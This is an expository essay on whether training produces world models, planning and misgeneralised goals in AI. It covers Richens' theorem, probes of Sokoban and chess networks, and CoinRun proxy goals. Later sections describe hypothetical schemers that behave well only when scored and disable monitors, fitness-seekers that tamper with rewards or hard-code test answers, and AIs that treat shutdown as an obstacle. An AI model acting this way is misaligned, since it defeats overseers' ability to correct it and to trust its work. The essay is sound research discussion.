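Richens and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for an agent in a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent can choose between at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A complete model of this world is a table of all these probabilities.

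The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of n simple ones, where n is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − d times the highest chance any agent could have, where d is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would repair the machine 50% of the time, a robot that succeeds 40% of the time has a failure rate of 0.2 on that goal.

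Suppose we want to find out what such an agent knows about a stiff gate, which opens with probability P when the agent pushes it. We tell the agent to push the gate ten times, going back to it after each push. Before it starts, the agent must choose an outcome with its first action, say by stepping left for "the gate opens at most r times" or right for "the gate opens more than r times", and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. It can't affect how often the gate opens, so its best strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome.

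If P is 0.3, the gate has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. As we raise r from zero, a perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" up to r = 2 and switches to "at most r" at r = 3. This switch implies that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes and a switch at r = 30, the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306. We can fill in the whole table without looking inside the agent by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

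Richens and colleagues compare their method with two better-known kinds of inference. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Their method infers the world model from behaviour and a known goal.

### How accurate the model must be

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error. If P̂ is the estimate, then for goals of depth greater than one

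|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For a gate that opens half the time (P = 0.5), the limits are:

| Depth of goals (n) | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A depth of 101 allows 50 pushes, because each push uses two simple goals (pushing the gate and getting a particular result) and the commitment at the start uses one. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 1,001 must contain a model as accurate, by this measure, as that of a perfect agent with goals of depth 101.

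The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the gate opens once in 1,000 pushes, the limit on the error for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited goals don't need to know about some unlikely transitions.

They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with more data could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered models was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. This suggests that the result doesn't require competence at every goal, although one small artificial world is weak evidence about realistic ones.

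The original proof uses unwieldy goals, such as "at most 25 openings in 50 pushes", which covers over 500 trillion different sequences of results. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, so an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof suggested. We could ask the agent to choose between one opening and several failures in a row. If P is 0.3, one opening has a 30% chance, three failures in a row have a 34% chance, and four have a 24% chance. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. These two choices alone put P between about 0.28 and 0.32.

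### Agents with one-step goals

The result is different for agents that only have to get the right outcome at the next step. Suppose an agent has to get through a gate immediately and can push or pull. If pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 10%, a perfect agent pushes, and it also pushes if the figures are 20% and 10%. It only needs to know which action is better, so we can learn almost nothing from its choice about how often either one works.

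Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all such one-step goals sets no useful limit on the error. Such an agent might contain a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. This fits the lower rungs of the ladder of mechanisms, where a thermostat with a welded dial needs no information about how fast the room loses heat. So even plentiful evidence for the feedback claim isn't evidence that selection produces world models.

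### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. One might hope to avoid the conclusion by letting the agent choose at random, but Cifuentes shows that this works only for agents with a high failure rate. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has a 50% chance of success. No agent can do better than 100%, so its failure rate never exceeds a half, yet it needs no knowledge of the gate at all. If the failure rate is below a half, the agent must bet more often on the likelier result when the difference is large enough, and we can again find the switch. With m pushes, Cifuentes's limit on the error is

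√( 2P(1 − P)L/m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − d)/(1 − 2d) )

For P = 0.5 and 50 pushes, this comes to 0.11 for a perfect agent, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem. At a failure rate of 0.4, it is 0.18 compared with 0.09. As the failure rate approaches a half, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

Cifuentes also proves that the same limit holds if the agent can't see which state it is in. Surprisingly, this is true even if every state looks the same. Such an agent can wander at random, and because the goals have no time limit, it will get back to the gate sooner or later. The gate opens as often for this agent as for one that can see, and only the first bet requires knowledge.

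It is hard to see how an agent with uninformative observations could have learned P. The theorem doesn't explain this and shows only that we can recover P from the agent's bets if it bets well. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. If the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent with uninformative observations could perform perfectly without knowing P. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

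### What the theorems leave open

These theorems assume a competent agent and don't show that natural selection, an evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent tends to produce one. They also assume that the agent accepts new goals and pursues them well, so it is already steerable. The theorems therefore can't support the many-goals claim. But if that claim is true, we should also expect the systems to contain accurate information about the consequences of their actions, because pursuing many long-horizon goals well requires it.

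Some theories hold that advanced cognition evolved because of special conditions, such as uncertain food or complicated social lives. Richens and colleagues use the result to suggest that simple either-or choices might have been enough, if animals had to get them right without practice because failure could kill them. This would explain why a successful animal needed a world model, but not how selection could have produced one through small improvements.

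Containing a world model also doesn't mean planning with it. An agent could instead look up its actions in a huge table that lists the best action for every combination of goal and history. The theorem implies that we could recover the transition probabilities from this agent just as well as from a planner, because the method uses only the agent's choices. Yet looking up an entry involves no prediction or comparison of plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it for planning. They also acknowledge that an agent might have a good model but plan so badly that their method would miss some of what it knows.

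Another test of flexibility, besides giving an agent new goals, is changing its environment. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt had shown that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, one that represents which variables affect which. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one, because the transition probabilities usually don't show which of two things that change together is the cause.

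### Reading plans from a Sokoban network

Researchers have to examine a trained system's internal states to find out whether it plans. Bush and colleagues did this for their network that plays Sokoban. In each puzzle, the player must push four boxes onto four marked squares on an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

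The network learned from reward over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it time to compute by running all three of its layers three times before every move, but they didn't build in a simulator of the game or a search procedure. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board.

The theorem about general agents doesn't apply to this network, because a player can't get from every position in a Sokoban puzzle to every other and the network has only one kind of goal. If the network contains a world model, that is separate evidence that training can produce one, and it suggests that competence at many goals isn't always necessary to form one.

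Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they asked of every square from which direction the player will next step onto it, and in which direction the player will next push a box off it. The answer to each question is one of the four directions or "never".

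They trained a linear probe to answer each question. For each of the five possible answers, the probe computes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers at the square, and its prediction is the answer with the highest sum. The probe has only 160 weights and takes no input from other squares, so it can't solve the puzzle itself. After training on 3,000 games, the probes predicted the network's later moves in 1,000 new games far better than similar probes given only the board. So the network must have worked out much of its future behaviour before carrying it out.

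The plans also improved with more computation. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the network got 15 extra rounds of computation, and the probes' predictions became more accurate with each round. During training, the extra rounds began to help the network solve more puzzles only after the probes could decode its plans reasonably well. This is what we would expect if the extra rounds helped because the network used them to plan.

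### Changing the plans

These correlations don't show that the plans affect what the network does. To test whether they do, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. They made 25 in which the player had to choose a route and 25 in which a box could take either route, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. The network normally took the short route.

The researchers then edited the network's activations as it played. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. An edit succeeded if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

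| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the player's route. This is probably because disturbing the short route can be enough to send the player along the only alternative. The clearest result is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where edits using the probe weights succeeded in 80.6% of cases and edits using random weights hardly ever did. The network still had to work out the rest of the long route and solve the puzzle, so the edits changed its plan without damaging its skill.

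The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. In some examples, it formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because something was in the way. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. They also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

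### A partial world model

Taufeeque and colleagues examined a similar Sokoban network without using probes. They found that 59 of its 96 channels directly represented future moves of the player or the boxes. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

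Some channels represent moves that are about to happen and others represent later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for one direction inhibit those for the other until only the stronger route remains. After the researchers removed the inhibitory connections, both routes stayed active.

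The weights that extend the network's routes encode where each push leaves a box, which is part of a world model, even though nobody trained the network to predict positions. The researchers understood this mechanism well enough to improve it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 helped it solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a real example of mesa-optimisation, or inner search. It does seem to search, since it builds several routes and discards some of them. It is more debatable whether it also has the internal objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The strength of a route's activations works as a rough score, but it doesn't reflect the small penalty the network received for every step in training. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect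 a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Its apparent preference for short routes is therefore partly an effect of timing, and it may have no internal measure of length that it minimises.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main features in four other networks they had trained from different random starting weights. That is a good rate of convergence, but all the networks had the same grid-based architecture.

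### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a trained network with an external search, a separate program that tries out possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, processes each position in a single pass, and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without the search, it reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

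Strong players can choose many moves by intuition, so the researchers looked for positions where intuition would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook. A player who doesn't foresee the rook's move has little reason to give up the knight.

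Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the rook would land (or its equivalent in other puzzles) sharply reduced Leela's preference for the correct first move, on average by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square where the first move lands and the one altered in the position, even the most influential other square had a much smaller effect.

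They also found an attention head that carries information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the first move. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, greatly reduced the probability of the correct move in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted where the player's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

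Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they traced only one line of play, and search would require comparing several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. In quieter positions it may rely mostly on heuristics, and the puzzles can't show how often it does.

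### When the network ignores what it has worked out

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the last. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues.

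Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could still predict the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Leela also estimates who will win, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to a learned preference for safe play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Its late layers gave more weight to the safety of its own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers edited one of these layers to give less weight to threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited version solved 519 more but failed at 129 that Leela had solved before.

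The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. Leela learned to imitate the results of an external search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search strongly favoured the correct move. Safe play presumably works well in ordinary games, and Leela carries it over to unusual positions where it is wrong. So even direct evidence of look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

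### Intelligence without representation

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. As Richens and colleagues summarise his view, all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that continually sense and act, without learning explicit representations of their surroundings. The walker that gets through the ten-junction maze just by looking supports this idea.

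But looking at the world shows only its current state. A Sokoban player can't see the result of a push before making it, and may not be able to undo it afterwards. Brooks's argument is therefore most convincing where the relevant information is visible at every step and mistakes are reversible. It is less convincing for long tasks in which an early action limits what is possible later, the kind of task for which the Sokoban network formed plans.

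Richens and colleagues think Brooks's view has largely been borne out in one respect, because agents trained without an explicit world model have learned a wide range of tasks. This doesn't settle the argument, because the Sokoban studies show that a network can develop part of a world model that nobody built in. A defender of Brooks could accept the theorem about general agents fairly easily, since it shows only that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices. The gigantic table would satisfy the theorem without representing the world in any ordinary sense. The Sokoban network is a harder case for the defender, because researchers found predictions of future moves inside it and changed its behaviour by editing them.

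In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues reported a network that plays chess at about grandmaster level without an external search. Sandmann and colleagues note that the network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Stockfish does search, so some of the benefit of searching probably reached the network through its training data. This makes the result weaker evidence that a large enough store of heuristics can replace looking ahead.

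Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network may also look ahead internally, because it resembles Leela in architecture and strength, but they didn't examine it. Removing external search therefore doesn't show how much the network looks ahead on its own. Leela seems to combine look-ahead with heuristics, and external search still helps it. With enough search, the full engine finds the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles.

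## Which goals selection produces

Selection may reliably produce systems that pursue goals without reliably producing any particular goal. The outer optimiser scores a system's behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every scored situation get the same score, which gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

### Red doors

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent whose goal is to reach a door therefore earns the same reward as one whose goal is to reach something red. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, both agents still navigate well, but the first goes to the door and the second to the red object. Adding a few mazes with blue doors to the training might have distinguished the two goals,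 but adding a million more with red doors would not have.

In symbols, training looks for

θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights, O_base is the selection criterion, O_mesa is the system's own goal, and π_θ is the behaviour that best serves that goal. The system's goal appears only in the second part, so it affects the score only through the behaviour it produces.

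Two goals can earn the same score even when the training environment contains enough information to tell them apart. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, a lamp comes on ten seconds after an agent presses a button, and the agent earns reward only when the lamp is on. Because of the delay, the timing of the reward shows that it is for the light and not for the press. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons both press as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

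### Nuts and contraception

A proxy goal is a goal that correlated with high scores during selection but differs from the selection criterion. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues against building superhuman AI, uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and breed. Their ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could have understood how food affects reproduction, and small mutations could produce an urge to hide nuts much more easily than a plan for spreading genes. The urge helps squirrels reproduce where winters are hard, but a squirrel that people feed all year would probably still hide nuts despite gaining little from it.

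This history is a plausible but untested reconstruction. The site also mentions experiments on beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that have been silenced. Those experiments are better evidence of a proxy because they separated the sound from the leak.

Contraception similarly separates the desire for sex from reproduction. People who acted on the desire used to have children often, whether or not they wanted them, but contraception lets them satisfy it without having any. They are still just as able to reach their goals, and Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible case of people pursuing their own goals while doing badly by evolution's criterion. According to another page on the If Anyone Builds It website, people also showed little enthusiasm for sperm and egg banks, although these offered some of them the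 chance to have hundreds of offspring.

Natural selection still acts on humans, however. If a desire for children is partly heritable, and people who have it leave more descendants, human goals may move closer to the selection criterion. Contraception shows that a proxy can diverge from that criterion when the environment changes faster than selection can respond, but it doesn't show that the proxy is permanent.

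### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks that learned proxy goals. They call it "goal misgeneralisation" when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Their agents learned to play simple video games with randomly generated levels, usually training on 100,000 of them.

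In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

Either "go right" or "go to the end wall" would explain the agent's behaviour. To test which it had learned, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies in the same system. Running right is a borderline goal because it has no end state, though the agent got past many different obstacles to keep doing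 it.

The other games produced different proxies:

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Agent went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | Yellow gem and red line | Agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

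The researchers also varied the position of the reward during training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in new places, and more randomness helped further. In the maze, they placed the cheese at random within a corner region whose size they varied from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions found cheese elsewhere more often, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This is surprising because going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. A proxy can evidently survive training even when pursuing it yields somewhat less reward than pursuing the intended goal. The maze network that Mini and colleagues later edited was trained with a 5 by 5 region and was attracted to both the cheese and the corner.

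### What later experiments found

These experiments showed that misgeneralisation was possible, and later ones examined how often and why it happens. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right. They then used their company's own algorithm to produce two candidate goals, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent that pursued both got 65.42% of the coins, and one that pursued the candidate a person had picked got 71.70%. The comparison with the standard agent isn't quite fair, because the company was testing its own product and its agents had practised on the new kind of level without reward. But the result suggests that a single human choice can help a lot once there are only two candidates.

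Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the yellow gem. They noticed that shrinking the original game's images for the network had made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem invisible only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it sees. A screen makes yellow from red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Which channel it learns to use is arbitrary, and this explains much of what had looked like a general preference for colour over shape.

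Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents, which makes their study unusually informative about whether training converges on the same behaviour. Trained agents took about four steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Most became similarly competent but differed in the goals they pursued. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. A study of a few dozen agents would probably have missed it.

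Training may fail to remove a proxy goal if too few training levels separate it from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this for scores between 0 and 1 in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the two goals, and suppose that training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, an agent that always pursues the proxy can meet this condition. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training, even if it scores 0 on every level that separates the goals. The theorem does not show that training will find such an agent.

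In their experiments with simulated mice in mazes, ordinary training often did find one:

| Intended goal | Proxy | Share of separating levels needed for ordinary training to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that greatly improved the result in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

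Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training in which a second program, the adversary, tries to choose levels where the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. If an agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will lose no more than ε in any mixture of the available levels.

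Actual methods only approximate this ideal. In the corner maze, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest adversary, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But when it had to estimate the best score in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

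### Motivations that cause their own selection

The behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies similar reasoning to the motivations of more advanced AI systems. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes it in terms of "cognitive patterns", such as a motivation together with the reasoning that serves it. In this model, a pattern is more likely to be present in the deployed system if the actions it causes in training are more effective at giving it influence after deployment.

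The causes form a chain. An action affects the result of a task, the result affects the reward, the reward affects which patterns training strengthens, and those patterns then influence what the deployed AI does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* identifies three main families of motivation that can do about equally well, and they aim at different points in the chain:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake.
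- Schemers want something that influence would later bring, such as long-term power, and seek reward as a means of getting it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user, which together earn a high score.

Suppose a coding AI can earn reward by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. An ideal fitness-seeker, schemer or kludge would do this, so seeing an AI do it doesn't reveal which of the three it is. The difference could matter a great deal later, because a fitness-seeker might tamper with its own score and a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge would be less likely to carry out a competent plan in an unfamiliar situation, because its drives suit the situations it met in training.

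The follow-up post acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them, which could be the most important influence. The model also leaves out cultural evolution, which, according to the post, explains much of human motivation. Even without these gaps, the model could not predict which motivation would develop when several cause the same behaviour in training.

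### What else decides between goals

Simplicity influences which goals selection produces. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more goals match the criterion only in training than match it everywhere, so the simplest matching goal is probably one that matches only in training. Early humans could sense sweetness and pain but not DNA, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn model of genetics. It would also have been slow to use. A child with that desire would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that dislikes pain would know at once to avoid it.

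Redwood Research thinks simplicity might favour fitness-seekers over schemers. Both have a single goal that applies everywhere, but a schemer also needs to keep checking whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If it always does in training, the machinery for acting otherwise goes unused and may weaken. This conjecture is reasonable, but nobody has measured how strong the effect would be.

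The order of learning also affects which goals selection produces. A drive that develops early can earn most of the score and leave little pressure for a better one, much as the ability that developed faster prevailed in Nguyen and Reddy's network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. Once it was good, it cut down nearly all the trees in most copies of its world and earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. Continued training can therefore correct an early proxy if the damage is reversible. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not recover.

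Variety in training removes proxies that work only in some situations. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples and avoid monsters. It could pick up shields for protection but got no reward for them. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, and in longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had also trained with no monsters around, and they went back to collecting apples.

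But variety could also favour reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that working out what the grader will score highly is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any scoring rule. Training on a thousand different tasks might eliminate goals like "go right" and "collect shields" while strengthening "do whatever earns reward here", since that works in all of them.

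### Can training pin the goal down?

Those who think training can select the intended goal don't need to show that it eliminates every alternative. "Reach a door" and "reach a door less than ten metres high" are different goals, but the difference doesn't matter if all the doors are lower than that. The alternatives that matter may also be quick to eliminate. If each new kind of situation ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 kinds would reduce a million candidates to about one. The experiments with shields and coins show that fairly modest changes in training can be enough, and an adversary can search for situations that expose a proxy without anyone having to guess the proxy beforehand.

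The large number of possible proxies doesn't make a bad one likely, because training favours some goals over others. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most inner optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong goal, but they count goals as if training were equally likely to produce each of them. Developers can also influence which goals training favours. Redwood Research mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that using it doesn't conflict with wanting to follow instructions. This could let a well-intentioned AI score nearly as well as one that only wants reward.

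The case against starts from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' explicit assumptions that developers can train the system in situations that separate the goals, and that the reward in those situations is correct. The first assumption may fail for the most dangerous situations, because developers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take control of its own oversight, and a capable AI may recognise a staged one. An adversary searching for regret would find none in a schemer that behaves perfectly whenever it thinks it is being scored.

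The second assumption fails if people reward answers that merely seem helpful. An AI that wants to seem helpful then scores at least as well as one that wants to be helpful, and scores better whenever the two goals conflict. Adding more cases where they conflict would strengthen the wrong goal.

*If Anyone Builds It* goes further and concludes that a superhuman AI would probably pursue something that seems pointless and alien to us. The game experiments support this less directly than they support the existence of proxies. The corner, the colour and the keys were all closely connected with reward in training, and a person looking at the training levels could have guessed each of them. But even an easily recognised goal can have bad results, since an agent that goes to the corner misses the cheese when it is somewhere else.

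Developers can prepare an agent for new conditions in advance, for example by putting blue doors in the maze before the agent meets one elsewhere. This is one advantage they have over natural selection, which could not prepare our ancestors for contraception before it was invented. But developers can do this only for differences that they foresee or that an adversary can generate, and only if they can score the result correctly.

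## Whether training language models on long tasks makes them goal-directed

An agent trained on CoinRun had only one task. A language model gets a new goal in almost every prompt, so it could be very good at pursuing goals without having one that lasts from prompt to prompt. Training on long tasks might only make the model more persistent at whatever people ask it to do, or might also give it goals of its own.

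### Predicting text and completing tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This training minimises

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the next token and p is the probability that the model gave it. Someone has already written the text, so a wrong prediction doesn't change what comes next. The model never has to recover from its own mistakes, and it would gain nothing by trying to steer the text towards some outcome.

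A language model learns a lot about goals from its training text. The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, points out that this text describes people who value their own survival and pursue power and resources. The model learns these patterns and can reproduce them when the context calls for it. To predict a novel, it may need to keep track of what the detective wants in one line and what the murderer wants in the next. Training to predict text therefore favours models that can represent many goals and switch between them, but it doesn't favour models that adopt any of those goals as their own.

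In reinforcement learning, the model acts and training scores the result. The quantity to maximise is

J = E[R(τ)]

where τ is the whole sequence of the model's actions and their consequences, R is the reward for that sequence, and E is the average over many attempts. Now the model's mistakes matter later on. If it deletes a file that it needs, the file is gone, and it earns the reward only if it finds another way to finish. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues state that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as optimisers.

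The pressure to recover from mistakes grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 2% of steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It then completes 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of 100-step tasks. If it learns to notice and repair nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate rises to 98% on the short tasks and 82% on the long ones. But each repair may need only local feedback, such as the result of rerunning a failed test. The calculation supports the claim that selection favours responding to feedback more directly than the claim that it favours long-term goals.

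### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 LessWrong post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, that success at long tasks and goal-directedness are more or less the same thing. His argument has four steps:

1. A long task in the real world, such as a large engineering project, meets obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. No system can write a complete plan in advance, because the plan would need a branch for every possible surprise. With three possible results per experiment, a series of 20 experiments already has about 3.5 billion branches. The system has to replan as it goes.
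3. Replanning leads to success only if the new plans keep aiming at the same end. A system that wandered off towards a new target after every obstacle would not reliably reach any of them.
4. Training for success at long tasks therefore favours systems that keep returning to some target, whatever gets in the way.

Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". He makes no claim about feelings or internal mechanisms, and he treats wanting as a matter of degree. He says the target may differ from what training rewarded, since a proxy goal can also produce success. In his view, a system that is good enough at getting round obstacles might treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

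*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument with three medical examples. An AI might cure Alzheimer's disease through a simple drug discovery, without much persistence. Cancer would probably require a much deeper understanding of biology. Curing ageing seems to require an AI dogged and strategic enough to work out what it needs to know and run its own experiments. Companies will keep pushing their systems towards harder problems, so the systems should become more driven, even if nobody intends this.

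The page also argues that tenacity is useful even when its target is slightly wrong. Early humans who kept trying to make a sharper axe left more descendants than those who lazed by the water, even though they weren't trying to have descendants. As an early sign of this effect, the page cites a computer-security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model behaved in a driven way, although its developers had trained it to solve puzzles generally and not to hack. That is some evidence that persistence carries over between kinds of task. But o1 was pursuing the exercise's goal, so the incident doesn't show that o1 had a goal of its own.

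### A goal for the duration of a task

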